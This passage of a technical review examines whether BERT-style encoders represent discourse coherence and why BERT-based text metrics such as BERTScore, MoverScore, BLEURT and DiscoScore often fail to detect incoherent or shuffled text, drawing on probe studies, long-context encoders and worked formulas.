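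So the new objective mostly improved the skill it trains. Iter and colleagues also say that ordering improved more than naming relations. They looked for surface cues by counting words such as "because" and "although" in pairs of Wikipedia sentences that only one of the two models had ordered correctly. Compared with the training data, these words were 15% more frequent in the pairs that only CONPONO got right and 11% more frequent in those that only BERT got right. Both models apparently rely on such words a good deal.

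CONPONO is the clearest evidence that BERT's training task limits it. It has the same 110 million parameters, 512-token window and training text as BERT-base, but it learned to order sentences much better. BERT-Large, with three times as many parameters, averages only 58.6 on the same tasks. Training on non-adjacent sentences seems to matter too, since the version trained only on adjacent ones (distance 1) lost most of the gain in ordering. Distances beyond 2 brought no further improvement, and the longest tried was four sentences, so the experiment can't show whether the same approach would teach a model how the parts of a long article fit together.

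RoBERTa-base's low average of 51.4 in these tests may reflect the use of its CLS vector rather than damage from dropping NSP. RoBERTa has no sentence-level training task, so nothing in its training teaches it to collect information in that vector. It was among the best models in the study by Koto and colleagues, who averaged its token vectors instead.

A better training task is not enough by itself either. ALBERT was trained on segment order from the start, but its frozen vectors were useless for finding intruder sentences in the experiment by Shen and colleagues.

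### How long the test texts were

If BERT's window were the main problem, its failures should appear in texts that don't fit. Almost all the texts in these studies do.

| Study | Texts | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Ettinger | Texts with the last word missing | 2 sentences |
| Pandia and colleagues | Mr. Brown's errands and similar texts | about 3 sentences |
| Chen and colleagues | Passages with a moved or foreign sentence | 5 or 6 sentences |
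| Koto and colleagues | Shuffled sentences | 3 to 7 sentences |
| Shen and colleagues | Documents with an intruder sentence | 3 to 8 sentences, about 130 tokens on average |
| Wu and colleagues | Scientific abstracts | about 13 units |
| Zhu and colleagues | Film reviews | up to 512 tokens |
| Laban and colleagues | Shuffled articles, bills and stories | up to 20 sentences |
| Huber and Carenini | Whole articles | any length, in windows of 512 tokens |

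The context window can't explain why BERT-base chose the same kind of connective for both versions of Mr. Brown's errands, or why it could barely put seven sentences in order, because the whole text fit in the window each time. Ordering scores also fell as the number of sentences grew from three to seven, though even the seven-sentence texts were far below the 512-token limit.

For a long text, though, the context window is enough to explain the limits. An essay of 2,000 words fills more than five windows, so BERT never reads the opening and the ending together and can't compare them, however much it knows about discourse. This follows from BERT's design, but none of these studies measured it. They contain very little direct evidence about how BERT judges long texts, because most of them used short texts or discarded long ones. Even the sliding windows that Huber and Carenini used to build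 trees only combine readings of shorter stretches.

BERT may also handle the longer inputs it can accept poorly because 90% of its training steps used sequences of only 128 tokens. This weakness would come from the training rather than the context window, though the two causes are hard to separate in practice.

### Encoders with longer windows

A longer window is the obvious remedy, but it requires much more computation with full attention. An input of 8,192 tokens is 16 times as long as BERT's maximum and needs 256 times as many comparisons between tokens. Longformer and BigBird, two encoders from 2020, reached 4,096 tokens by skipping most of these comparisons. In both, a token attends mainly to its neighbours, while a few special tokens exchange information with the whole text. BigBird also adds some links between random positions.

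*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced ModernBERT, which reads up to 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. Some of its layers use full attention, and the others use only local attention. It has become a common starting point for new encoders, including Polish and Portuguese ones. Researchers are also trying other designs, as in *Avey-B* (2026).

There seems to be no published test of whether ModernBERT or its successors recognise discourse relations or coherence across a long text. ModernBERT's own evaluation focuses mainly on classification and retrieval (finding documents that match a query). Research on coherence has continued with other texts, such as the emails, forum posts, business reviews and GPT-3-written stories used in *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (2025).

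Existing tests show that a longer window can be useful. *Long-Context Encoder Models for Polish Language Understanding* (2026) compares an encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens with two that are limited to 512. The new model did clearly better on the four of 25 datasets whose texts run well past 512 tokens, and about as well as the others on most of the datasets with short texts. This is consistent with the older models losing information because they cut off the ends of long texts. But a model may classify a film review better when given more of it, without representing how its parts fit together.

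*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) comes closer to testing whether distant text matters. The paper used ModernBERT to find passages in company reports longer than 8,192 tokens. When the encoder processed each report in overlapping windows, the search scored 25.4 out of 100. When it processed the whole report at once, well beyond the length it had trained on, the score rose to 43.1, which surprised the researchers. Text outside the window evidently improved the vectors for individual passages, though in a company report the useful text might be only the company's name or the year.

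Other results show that a model can accept a long input without using it well. According to *moBERTo* (2026), ModernBERT-base's score for retrieving Portuguese texts fell from 0.41 at 512 tokens to 0.29 at 8,192. A version trained further in Portuguese, on sequences of only 1,024 tokens, scored 0.58 at 512 tokens and 0.62 at 8,192. In this case the weakness at long lengths came largely from the training language, and extra training on long sequences brought no consistent improvement.

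*Polish ModernBERT* (2026) describes encoders that come in two versions, one for 512 tokens and one for 8,192, with the same architecture, vocabulary and number of parameters. Researchers could use them to test whether a longer context window helps a model judge coherence, by shuffling the sections of long articles and comparing how often each version detects the change. The long version has had additional training, however, so a fair test would also need a short version with an equal amount of extra training on short sequences.

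### Whether models use distant text

A model with a long window might still use little of it, because the nearby text is often enough to predict a word. In "She asked the bank for a ___", "loan" is a good guess whatever came pages earlier. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) studies this bias towards nearby context as a property of language itself, and notes that language models often make little use of distant text even with large windows. If that holds for encoders, a longer window would add little without a training task that rewards using the wider context, as CONPONO does over a few sentences.

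It isn't clear how much context a model needs to identify even a single discourse relation. *An Analysis of Sentential Neighbors in Implicit Discourse Relation Prediction* (2024) points out that two sentences may not contain enough information to show how they are related, so a classifier may also need the sentences around them.

The most direct tests of distant context were run on decoder models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that models could find a distant passage when it shared a word with the question. When the question only described the passage in other words, every model tested failed to find it at a distance, including one with 70 billion parameters, although descriptions worked when the passage was close. In a long version of Mara's story, such a model might find the right page when asked about the "loan" but not when asked about "borrowing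 money". This resembles the surface-cue account of BERT, but in much larger models. The models include Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which are far behind the best systems of late 2026.

A model may also find a distant passage without using it to interpret the text. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with familiar expressions whose meaning depends on a much earlier passage. Suppose a story mentions a cook's torn sack of beans, and hundreds of pages later the cook spills the beans. Without the earlier passage, most readers would assume that the cook had revealed a secret. The researchers asked models to recall the earlier passage and to interpret the expression both with and without it. DeepSeek V4 Flash still recalled the passage perfectly at 512,000 and one million tokens, but it interpreted the expression correctly less often. Some other models also failed to recall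 the passage, which may explain their wrong interpretations.

These models have windows a thousand or more times as long as BERT's. So, at least for decoder models, a longer window doesn't by itself ensure that distant text affects how a sentence is interpreted. Encoders may behave differently because they use context from both directions and are trained on a different task.

### Larger models

Making BERT larger helps only a little. BERT-Large beats BERT-base by 0.9 points on DiscoEval and by a few points in Koto and colleagues' probes. Size helps more on some related tasks. On COPA, which tests causes and effects, Iter and colleagues report 62% for BERT-base and 69% for BERT-Large. CONPONO, which is the same size as BERT-base, also reached 69%, so on this test a better training task helped as much as a larger model.

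Decoder models cover a much wider range of sizes. In the probes by Eichin and colleagues, accuracy at naming discourse relations rose within the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families by a similar amount each time the parameter count grew by the same factor. The models processed the documents in stretches of up to 4,000 tokens, so each pair of passages had plenty of surrounding context.

Size was not the only thing that mattered, though. Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, got the best results, beating the versions of Llama and Qwen with about twice as many parameters. Phi-4, trained mainly on English, did worse than a Qwen model of similar size. The probe on Aya-23-35B recognised contrast and concession well but explanation poorly, often confusing it with elaboration, the most common label.

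One comparison by Eichin and colleagues counts against the idea that BERT-type models are too small for the task. The best decoder probe beat a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-base by 10.3 points when the encoder was trained on all 13 languages and every style of annotation at once. But when they fine-tuned a separate copy of the encoder for each dataset, the copies scored about 66%, which is 17.8 points above the joint encoder and ahead of the best probe at about 58%. An encoder of modest size can therefore recognise many relations after enough training on labelled examples. The higher score doesn't show that the small encoder is better than the decoder at recognising relations, because fine-tuning lets an encoder learn the habits of a particular set of annotators, which a probe on a frozen model can do only to a limited extent.

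Larger models seem to have a clearer advantage in tracking contradictions. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* tests models on 25 pairs of short stories, with the two versions in each pair differing in one early passage. In one version, for instance, Mary is a vegetarian, so it makes no sense when she later orders a cheeseburger. The test was whether a linear probe could distinguish the versions using the model's internal values, either at the end of the contradictory sentence or at the end of the story.

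| Model | Accuracy at the contradiction | Accuracy at the story's end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 85.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 94.2 | 81.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 80.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 95.8 | 81.7 |
| Llama 8B, trained to reason | 85.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 84.2 | 62.5 |

All six models showed a signal at the contradiction, but it was much weaker by the end of the story, especially in the small models. The stories are far shorter than the models' context windows, so lack of space isn't the reason. The researchers suggest that the models may lose the information or leave it at the contradictory sentence, where later words can still reach it through attention. The probe could also be detecting surprise instead of incoherence. The 25 pairs contain no stories that would separate the two, such as one with a good plot twist,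 which is surprising but coherent.

With 50 stories, each percentage has a standard error of roughly 3 to 7 points. The larger model in each family still did better, with a lead of 13 to 15 points at the end of the story. The smaller Qwen 2.5 model's ratings hardly reflected the difference it had detected, averaging 6.63 out of 7 for the coherent stories and 6.61 for the incoherent ones. These results don't transfer directly to BERT, because every token in an encoder can attend to the whole text, so the last token has no special role.

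Making a model larger doesn't remove the influence of matching words either. *When Context Misleads* reports this influence for short Dutch texts in decoder models from 125 million to about nine billion parameters. In one text, Megan eats a yellow pear but not a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The models still gave "apple" a lower probability here than in a version where Megan had eaten one before, so the earlier mention of an apple weakened their response to the incoherence but didn't cancel it.

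A probe on a Dutch version of GPT-2 medium also told four versions of such texts apart with 71.9% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The 71.9% is probably too high, because the researchers took the best test result from 40 rounds of training, and each test set had only about 32 texts. Even so, a model of roughly BERT-Large's size appears to hold a fair amount of information about whether three sentences fit together.

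### Encoder or decoder

BERT's design might limit it in ways that size cannot fix. *How Does Pretraining Improve Discourse-Aware Translation?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared BERT, GPT-2 and BART by training the same kind of classifier on their frozen vectors for pairs of PDTB passages. BART, which has both an encoder and a decoder, did best, but no layer of any model reached 60% on the 19 relation labels. BERT and BART both peaked in the ninth layer. GPT-2 scored highest in the first layer and then declined, which suggests that most of its score came from the words themselves.

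All three models did much worse on relations without a connective. In all but the last layers of BART, the vector of the connective alone was more useful to the classifier than the vectors of the two passages. Models evidently depend on connectives regardless of their design.

BART's lead is also hard to attribute to its design, because BART was trained on ten times as much text as BERT, and part of its training was to put shuffled sentences back in order. The rankings by Koto and colleagues have the same problem, because the models differ in data and training tasks as well as in reading direction. To isolate the effect of design, researchers would need encoders and decoders that are otherwise alike. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) provides an open suite of such pairs, and researchers could run the discourse tests in use since 2019 on them.

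## Why BERT-based metrics miss incoherence

A BERT-based metric has two parts. The encoder turns the text into vectors, and a formula or a small trained layer turns the vectors into a score. If the metric gives an incoherent text a good score, the encoder may lack information about how the sentences are related, or the second part may not use that information. A better encoder would help only in the first case.

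BERTScore (2019), MoverScore (2019) and BLEURT (2020) became common metrics of this kind. All three compare a machine-written text, the candidate, with a human-written one, the reference. Researchers still use them. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) applies BERTScore to text about air quality, *BioPars* (2025) describes MoverScore as a measure for a Persian biomedical model, and *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) uses BLEURT on reconstructed sentences.

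### How BERTScore compares two texts

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed the metric for single sentences, such as translations and image captions. The encoder reads the reference and the candidate separately. If xᵢ is the vector of a reference token and yⱼ that of a candidate token, their cosine similarity is

s(i, j) = xᵢ·yⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yⱼ‖).

The metric calculates this for every pair of tokens, then keeps only the best match for each token:

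recall R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j)

precision P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ s(i, j)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Here |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens in the two texts. Recall falls if the candidate leaves something out, and precision falls if it adds something. Users can also give rare words more weight.

Suppose the reference is "She asked for a loan. The bank refused." and the candidate has the same sentences in the wrong order: "The bank refused. She asked for a loan." The table gives invented similarities for the four main words, with the candidate's words in rows and the reference's in columns.

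| | asked | loan | bank | refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.45 | 0.62 | **0.95** | 0.58 |
| refused | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.56 | **0.94** |
| asked | **0.96** | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| loan | 0.58 | **0.97** | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Each word's best match is its own copy in the other text. The four best matches average 0.955 both by row and by column, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.955.

The formula does not depend on the positions of the matching words. If the vectors stayed the same, putting the candidate's sentences back in order would only rearrange the rows of the table, without changing the averages. With fixed word vectors, every word would match its copy perfectly and any order would score 1. The swap lowers the candidate's score by 0.045 only because BERT's vectors also reflect a word's position and surroundings.

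A coherent paraphrase could easily score lower than the disordered copy. If the candidate were "She applied for credit. The lender declined", the best matches might be 0.84, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.86, for an F1 of 0.845. Harmless rewording and real disorder both lower the similarities, and the average doesn't distinguish between them.

Zhang and colleagues point out that BLEU, an older metric that counts shared words and short phrases, barely penalises a text for turning "A because B" into "B because A". They argue that contextual vectors solve this problem by capturing order. They tested this on pairs of questions whose words had been swapped, as when "flights from New York to Florida" becomes "flights from Florida to New York". The chance that a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one was 0.69 with BERTScore and 0.53 with BLEU, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

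So the vectors carry some information about order into the score. A BERT model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases scored 0.35 on the same test when trained without such swaps and 0.83 when trained with them. BERT can evidently learn to detect most of these swaps, but fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the result doesn't show that the original vectors already contained the information. Each swap was also within a single sentence.

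### MoverScore and BLEURT

MoverScore replaces the best match with the cheapest overall match. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, give each word a weight and calculate the least effort needed to move all the weight from one text to the other:

cost = min Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ.

Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the vectors of words i and j, and Fᵢⱼ is the weight moved between them. The total weight moved from or to each word must equal that word's own weight. One word can therefore match several, as when "canoe" splits its weight between "boat" and "on". The total weighted distance doesn't depend on the order of the words, except through their vectors. The metric can also compare pairs of neighbouring words, but swapping two sentences changes only the pairs at the sentence boundaries.

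BLEURT has no such restriction. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, let BERT read the reference and candidate together and predict a human rating from the CLS vector:

rating = W·v(CLS) + b,

where training sets W, b and BERT's own parameters. Since attention connects every word in both texts, the model could learn to penalise a bad order.

BLEURT's training does little to teach it to detect sentences in the wrong order. It first learned from about 6.5 million pairs of passages, made by altering 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia. The alterations were filling in masked words, translating the passage into another language and back, and dropping words, none of which deliberately reorders sentences. For each pair, BERT learned to predict several measures of similarity, including BLEU and BERTScore. It then learned from human ratings of individual translated sentences, which couldn't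 reflect sentence order. The reference and candidate also have to share BERT's 512-token window, which leaves about half for each.

### Shared words count for a lot

Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, examined what these metrics respond to. They modelled each metric's score for a pair of sentences as a weighted sum:

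score = α·meaning + β·syntax + γ·overlap + δ·word forms + error.

The researchers used human ratings to measure meaning. For syntax, they counted the changes needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's. They measured overlap as the share of words in common, regardless of order, and used adapted word vectors to roughly measure similarity in word forms. They put all the measures on the same scale, so the weights are comparable. The table gives the weights for translated sentences, and its last column gives the share of the variation in scores that the model explains.

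| Metric | Meaning | Syntax | Overlap | Word forms | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 74% |
| MoverScore | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.06 | 76% |
| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 57% |

Word overlap has more than twice the weight of meaning in BERTScore and MoverScore. BLEURT, which was trained on human ratings, responds more to meaning. The gap between overlap and meaning may be somewhat exaggerated, because ratings of single sentences are noisy and noise in a measure tends to reduce its weight.

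A second test used 1,452 news sentences. Each had a paraphrase that professional translators had worded as differently as possible, and a damaged copy in which the researchers had shuffled the nouns. In one headline, for example, "lobster dive" became "dive lobster". The metrics clearly favoured the damaged copies. On 100 pairs from another dataset, where the paraphrases shared more words with the original, they tended to favour the paraphrases. The news sentences are a deliberately hard case and were machine-translated from German, but the result matches the toy example.

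This evidence on coherence is indirect, since Kaster and colleagues worked with single sentences and had no measure of discourse in their model. But if a sentence can score highly with its nouns shuffled, a text with its sentences shuffled probably can too, because each sentence is still intact.

### DiscoScore

In *DiscoScore*, Zhao, Strube and Eger (2022) tried to add the missing information through the formula. Their metric still uses BERT and a reference, but it draws on centering theory to track what each text is about. They call each such thing a focus. In the simpler version every noun is a focus, and in the other a cluster of similar nouns counts as one.

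The first variant, DS-Focus, adds up the vectors z of all the tokens that mention a focus v:

F(v) = Σ z(u), over all tokens u that mention v.

It then compares these sums between the candidate and the reference:

DS-Focus = (1/N) Σᵥ ‖F_cand(v) − F_ref(v)‖.

The sum covers the foci that both texts share, N is the number of foci in the candidate, and a smaller distance is better. If the reference mentions the bank twice and the candidate mentions it five times, the candidate's sum contains three extra vectors and the distance is large. DS-Focus therefore penalises needless repetition. But swapping sentences doesn't change which mentions are summed, so order affects the score only through changes in the vectors, as in BERTScore. The formula as printed also gives a candidate that shares no focus with the reference a distance of 0, the same as a perfect copy.

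The second variant, DS-Sent, does use the order of sentences. For each sentence i and each later sentence j, it sets

A(i, j) = 1 / (j − i)

if the two share a focus, and 0 otherwise. A weighted version multiplies this by the number of foci they share. With the sentence vectors as the rows of a matrix S, the metric calculates

Ŝ = (A + I)S,

where I is the identity matrix. Each sentence vector thus takes in the vectors of later sentences on the same subject, with nearer sentences counting for more. The metric summarises the rows of Ŝ by their mean, maximum, minimum and sum, and takes the cosine similarity between the candidate's summary and the reference's.

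Suppose two sentences with vectors s₁ and s₂ both mention the bank. In the original order, the rows of Ŝ are s₁ + s₂ and s₂, which add up to s₁ + 2s₂. Swapping the sentences changes the total to 2s₁ + s₂, even if BERT's vectors stay the same.

### Twelve systems and 66 pairs

The main test used *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a collection of machine-written summaries of news stories. Experts rated the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Zhao, Strube and Eger averaged each summarisation system's scores and compared how the metrics and the experts ranked the systems. They report Kendall's correlation multiplied by 100. The last column of the table converts each correlation into pairs of systems, assuming no ties.

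| Metric | Correlation with rated coherence | Pairs in the right order, out of 66 |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 30.30 | 43 |
| MoverScore | 36.36 | 45 |
| BLEURT | 45.45 | 48 |
| RC | 45.45 | 48 |
| DS-Sent, nouns, unweighted | 48.48 | 49 |
| LC | 51.52 | 50 |
| BARTScore | 60.61 | 53 |
| DS-Focus, clusters of nouns | 69.70 | 56 |
| DS-Focus, nouns | 75.76 | 58 |

RC and LC, measures from 2012, use neither BERT nor a reference. They count words that tie a text together, for example by repeating an earlier word. BARTScore measures how probable one text is given another, according to the BART model.

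According to the paper, most BERT-based metrics correlate much worse with rated coherence than these early discourse measures. BERTScore and RC differ by five pairs of systems, and BLEURT ties with RC.

The full dataset has 17 systems. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) divides them into three that copy sentences from the article, 13 that write their own and one that takes the first three sentences. Zhao, Strube and Eger say they kept only summaries from systems that write their own sentences, but they list 12 of these rather than 13. The correlations confirm that they used 12. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, so reversing one pair changes the correlation by 2/66, or 3.03 points, and all the values in the table are multiples of that.

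With so few systems, chance matters a great deal. For n systems ranked at random, the standard deviation of Kendall's correlation is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))),

which is 0.22 for 12 systems. BERTScore's 0.30 is less than one and a half standard deviations above zero, so this test can't show that it does better than random scores, let alone that RC beats it. DS-Focus, at 0.76, is well beyond chance.

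The choice of systems also matters. Across all 17, Fabbri and colleagues found that BERTScore had a correlation of 0.21 with coherence and MoverScore 0.19, which reverses their order. The highest correlation, 0.40, was for a metric that counts shared strings of letters.

BARTScore also comes closer to DS-Focus than the table suggests. Each article comes with 11 references, and BARTScore normally averages its scores over them. When Zhao, Strube and Eger took the highest score instead, BARTScore's correlation with coherence rose to 78.79, one pair better than DS-Focus. DS-Focus still had the higher average correlation across all four ratings, at 75.00 against 65.91.

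### Agreement with raters for other reasons

A metric can rank systems by coherence without detecting incoherence, because weak systems tend to be weak in several ways at once. Steen and Markert illustrated this on the 17 systems with two measures that ignore coherence. Counting capital letters gave a correlation of 0.42 with rated coherence, since only three systems produced capital letters. Giving a point to every system built on a pretrained transformer gave a correlation of 0.58.

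They also found this problem in a real metric, GRUEN, which combines BERT-based scores for the grammar of each sentence with a penalty for repetition and a measure of similarity between neighbouring sentences. Its correlation of 0.72 was among the highest in their study, but it picked an intact summary over a shuffled one only 50.4% of the time. One of its grammar scores and the repetition penalty together gave a correlation of 0.71, and neither depends on sentence order.

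DS-Focus may owe its success to something similar. Zhao, Strube and Eger observe that the machine-written summaries repeat nouns more than the references do, and attribute this to needless repetition in poor summaries. In one summary, a guard's fall is "caught on camera camera camera". Fabbri and colleagues found that the number of repeated words correlated with coherence at −0.38, almost as strongly as their best metric did. RC and LC complicate this explanation, because they reward repetition and still agree with the raters to some extent. They may be counting a more useful kind of repetition, such as a name that recurs from one sentence to the next.

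Repetition is a real fault, but a metric that detects it may still miss sentences in the wrong order. A shuffle test would help settle what DS-Focus measures, but the paper doesn't include one.

The ratings don't isolate coherence either. DS-Focus agrees better with the ratings for fluency (78.79) and relevance (81.82) than with the ratings for coherence, and the paper reports that coherence mostly rises and falls with the other qualities. In *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), annotators who used SummEval's four criteria hardly agreed with each other and seemed to have trouble telling the criteria apart.

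The references are another weak point. Many summaries in the underlying news dataset are bullet points run together, and Fabbri and colleagues show two that experts rated only 3.0 and 2.0 out of 5 for coherence. A metric that rewards similarity to such a text won't reliably reward coherence, whatever its encoder or formula. The ten other references for each article may be better.

The summaries are also short, averaging 3.13 sentences, so a typical one has only two transitions between sentences. A metric could do well on all of them without being able to judge how the sections of a long report fit together.

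### Single summaries and translations

DiscoScore's advantage disappears when it grades individual summaries. The table gives correlations averaged over all the ratings, for SummEval and for NeR18, another set of news summaries. PRISM, a metric similar to BARTScore, uses a translation model.

| Metric | SummEval | NeR18 |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 14.13 | 24.78 |
| PRISM | 14.92 | 18.89 |
| DS-Focus, nouns | 10.81 | 10.42 |
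| DS-Sent, nouns, unweighted | 15.71 | 3.81 |

All of these are low, and DS-Focus is the worst of the four on SummEval. Averaging over 100 articles can reveal a small tendency that is useless for judging one text. Zhao, Strube and Eger argue that ranking systems correctly matters most, because researchers usually compare systems that way. But someone who wants to know whether a particular essay is coherent needs a metric that is accurate on individual texts.

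The results on translated news are mixed. For Chinese to English, the researchers calculated Pearson's correlation between the systems' average scores and their average expert ratings, which were based on marked errors. This correlation depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. DS-Sent reached 70.77, ahead of BARTScore at 45.57 and DS-Focus at 42.12. On single documents, BARTScore was ahead with 34.90, and both DiscoScore variants were close to 20. DS-Sent, the better variant for translations, had done worse than DS-Focus on summaries.

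A further test covered single documents in four other language pairs. MoverScore averaged 33.25, BERTScore 32.81, DS-Sent 30.56 and DS-Focus 15.66. RC and LC, which had matched or beaten the BERT-based metrics on summaries, fell to 7.77 and 5.14. This test is weak evidence about coherence, because its document ratings are averages of ratings for individual sentences and measure whether a translation conveys the original's meaning. Zhao, Strube and Eger warn that such averages may cancel out the effect of incoherence.

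The translated documents average 9 to 15 sentences, depending on the language. They are the longest texts in the paper, which excludes translations over 512 tokens.

### Encoder or formula

According to Zhao, Strube and Eger, BERT-based metrics recognise coherence poorly because BERT and most of its variants capture discourse only to a certain extent. They cite three studies for this, but none of them shows that this limitation causes the metrics' poor performance.

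Koto and colleagues probed pretrained models for information about discourse, but they didn't test a metric. In the shuffle test by Laban and colleagues, BERT-base was right 85.1% of the time without any training on the task. They reported the sharp drop in accuracy on shuffled blocks for GPT-2 medium, not BERT-base. Beyer and colleagues tested only decoder models.

The 85.1% even suggests the opposite explanation, because it comes from BERT's predictions of hidden words, which BERTScore doesn't use. The same model can therefore respond to disorder under one scoring method and barely respond under another. In an earlier paper, Kaster and colleagues, two of whom later co-wrote DiscoScore, argue that understanding BERT alone isn't enough to explain a metric, because metrics combine its vectors in different ways.

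DiscoScore's results also point to the formula. The paper tested both variants with three encoders: plain BERT, BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another, and CONPONO, the version of BERT trained further on the order and distance of sentences. The table gives correlations on SummEval, averaged over the four ratings.

| Encoder | DS-Focus, nouns | DS-Sent, nouns, unweighted |
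|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.97 | 35.61 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on logical inference | 70.45 | 56.82 |
| CONPONO | 75.00 | 23.48 |

BERTScore averages 41.67 on the same ratings. DS-Focus scores 30 points higher with plain BERT, and switching to CONPONO adds only 3 more. The encoder matters much more for DS-Sent, but CONPONO gives the worst result there, even though it is better than BERT at ordering sentences. An encoder that captures discourse better doesn't necessarily make a better metric. The researchers also chose the encoder for each variant from these SummEval results, so the best figures are somewhat inflated.

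Changing DS-Sent's formula lowered its average, even with the same encoder. Removing the links between sentences that share a focus reduced it from 56.82 to 46.21. Keeping the links but matching each sentence vector with its closest counterpart, as BERTScore does with tokens, reduced it to 21.97.

These comparisons show that the formula strongly affects agreement with human ratings, but not that DS-Focus extracts information about discourse from BERT, since it may mainly be counting repeated nouns. To test whether BERTScore misses incoherence because of its formula or its encoder, researchers could use the same encoder to score intact and shuffled summaries with BERTScore, the probabilities of masked words, and a small classifier on the frozen vectors. If only BERTScore failed to tell the intact summaries from the shuffled ones, the formula would be at fault.

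Changing the formula can't fully solve the problem for texts longer than the context window. A formula could compare vectors from separate windows, much as DS-Sent compares sentences, but BERT's attention doesn't connect those windows, so the formula alone would have to capture how distant parts are related.

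## How long texts are scored now

An encoder limited to 512 tokens can't process a 2,000-word essay in one pass. A metric built on it has to cut the essay short, score the sentences one by one and average the results, or slide a window along the text, and each of these methods misses some faults.

Truncating the text is the crudest method. The metric scores only the opening, so replacing the rest with unrelated text would not change the score.

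Averaging covers the whole text but misses faults that involve more than one sentence. Suppose a long version of Mara's story has 100 sentences. Sentence 5 is "The bank turned her down", and sentence 80 is "She had now repaid the bank's loan." If the metric scores each sentence alone, the story's score is

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₀) / 100.

Changing sentence 5 to "The bank lent her the money" removes the contradiction, but only s₅ can change, and it will hardly do so because both versions are good sentences. The metric scores sentence 80 without using sentence 5, so s₈₀ stays the same. A better encoder wouldn't help, since no term in the sum depends on both sentences. With a human-written reference, the metric could detect that sentence 5 differs from its counterpart, but it might penalise a harmless difference just as much.

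Windows help only if both sentences fall inside the same window. With windows of 20 sentences, moved along one sentence at a time, the story has 81 windows, and none contains both sentence 5 and sentence 80. If the two sentences were only 15 apart, five windows would contain both. Even if the contradiction lowered the score of each of those windows by 0.2, the average would fall by only about 0.012 (0.2 × 5/81).

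### Translation metrics on longer passages

*MetaDocEval* (Dahan, Bawden and Yvon, 2026) tested whether translation metrics are more accurate when they score more sentences at once. It applied eight metrics to translations from English into French, Spanish and German, using windows of one, three, six and nine sentences. The documents averaged 11.3 sentences. For each kind of damage, it counted how often a metric scored the original translation above the damaged one. Guessing would do this half the time.

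The researchers designed some of the damage to be undetectable within a single sentence. A language model replaced a repeated word with a synonym, mixed past tenses, or exchanged conjunctions for near-synonyms. As a control, they also split sentences in two at a comma. The table gives the percentage of documents in which the original scored higher. A high percentage for the control means the scoring method penalized a harmless change.

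| Change | BERTScore, 1 sentence | BERTScore, 9 sentences | CometKiwi, 1 sentence | CometKiwi, 9 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for a repeated word | 79 | 79 | 38 | 58 |
| Mixed past tenses | 66 | 68 | 32 | 52 |
| Different conjunctions | 77 | 76 | 34 | 50 |
| Harmless split | 95 or more | – | 68 | 85 |

BERTScore does fairly well, but giving it a wider window makes no difference. Dahan and colleagues found that the human reference contained the original wording in 56% of the synonym cases and the replacement in under 5%. BERTScore could therefore prefer the original by matching words one sentence at a time.

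CometKiwi, an encoder trained on human ratings, compares a translation with its source and needs no reference. With the wider window, its accuracy on the damaged texts rises by 16 to 20 points, but the rate at which it penalises harmless splits also rises by 17 points. The accuracy gain may therefore come from greater sensitivity to any edit rather than from using context.

MetricX-24, a trained metric that uses both source and reference, did better. With nine sentences instead of one, its results rose from about 50% to 62% on conjunctions and from 67% to 74% on tenses. The tense test is less clean than the others because, for one of the two translation systems, only 54% of the altered sentences were still acceptable on their own.

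With single-sentence windows, nearly all the metrics detected removed, repeated or shuffled sentences at least 90% of the time. This is weak evidence that they measure coherence, because each metric compared the text with a source or reference, and a moved sentence no longer matches the one in the same position there. Accuracy fell with wider windows because the intact sentences made the changes harder to detect.

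Dahan and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics captures coherence across a document, and they recommend windows of about three sentences as a compromise. This makes sense for finding local faults, but a three-sentence window can't connect sentences more than two places apart, so it can't measure global coherence.

### Adding discourse structure

Another program can first label a text's structure, and a metric can then score those labels instead of relying on an encoder's vectors to reveal the structure.

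Positional Discourse Divergence (PDD), which Liu, Su and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unlocking Structure Measuring*, works this way. A classifier gives each sentence a role, such as reporting the main event of a news story or one of its consequences. The metric divides the candidate and a reference into N sections, or bins, and compares how common each role is in matching bins:

PDD = (1/N) Σₙ Σᵣ pₙ(r) log [pₙ(r) / qₙ(r)].

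Here pₙ(r) is the share of sentences with role r in bin n of the reference, and qₙ(r) is the share in the candidate. The metric adds a small constant to every share to avoid dividing by zero. A PDD of 0 means the roles are distributed identically.

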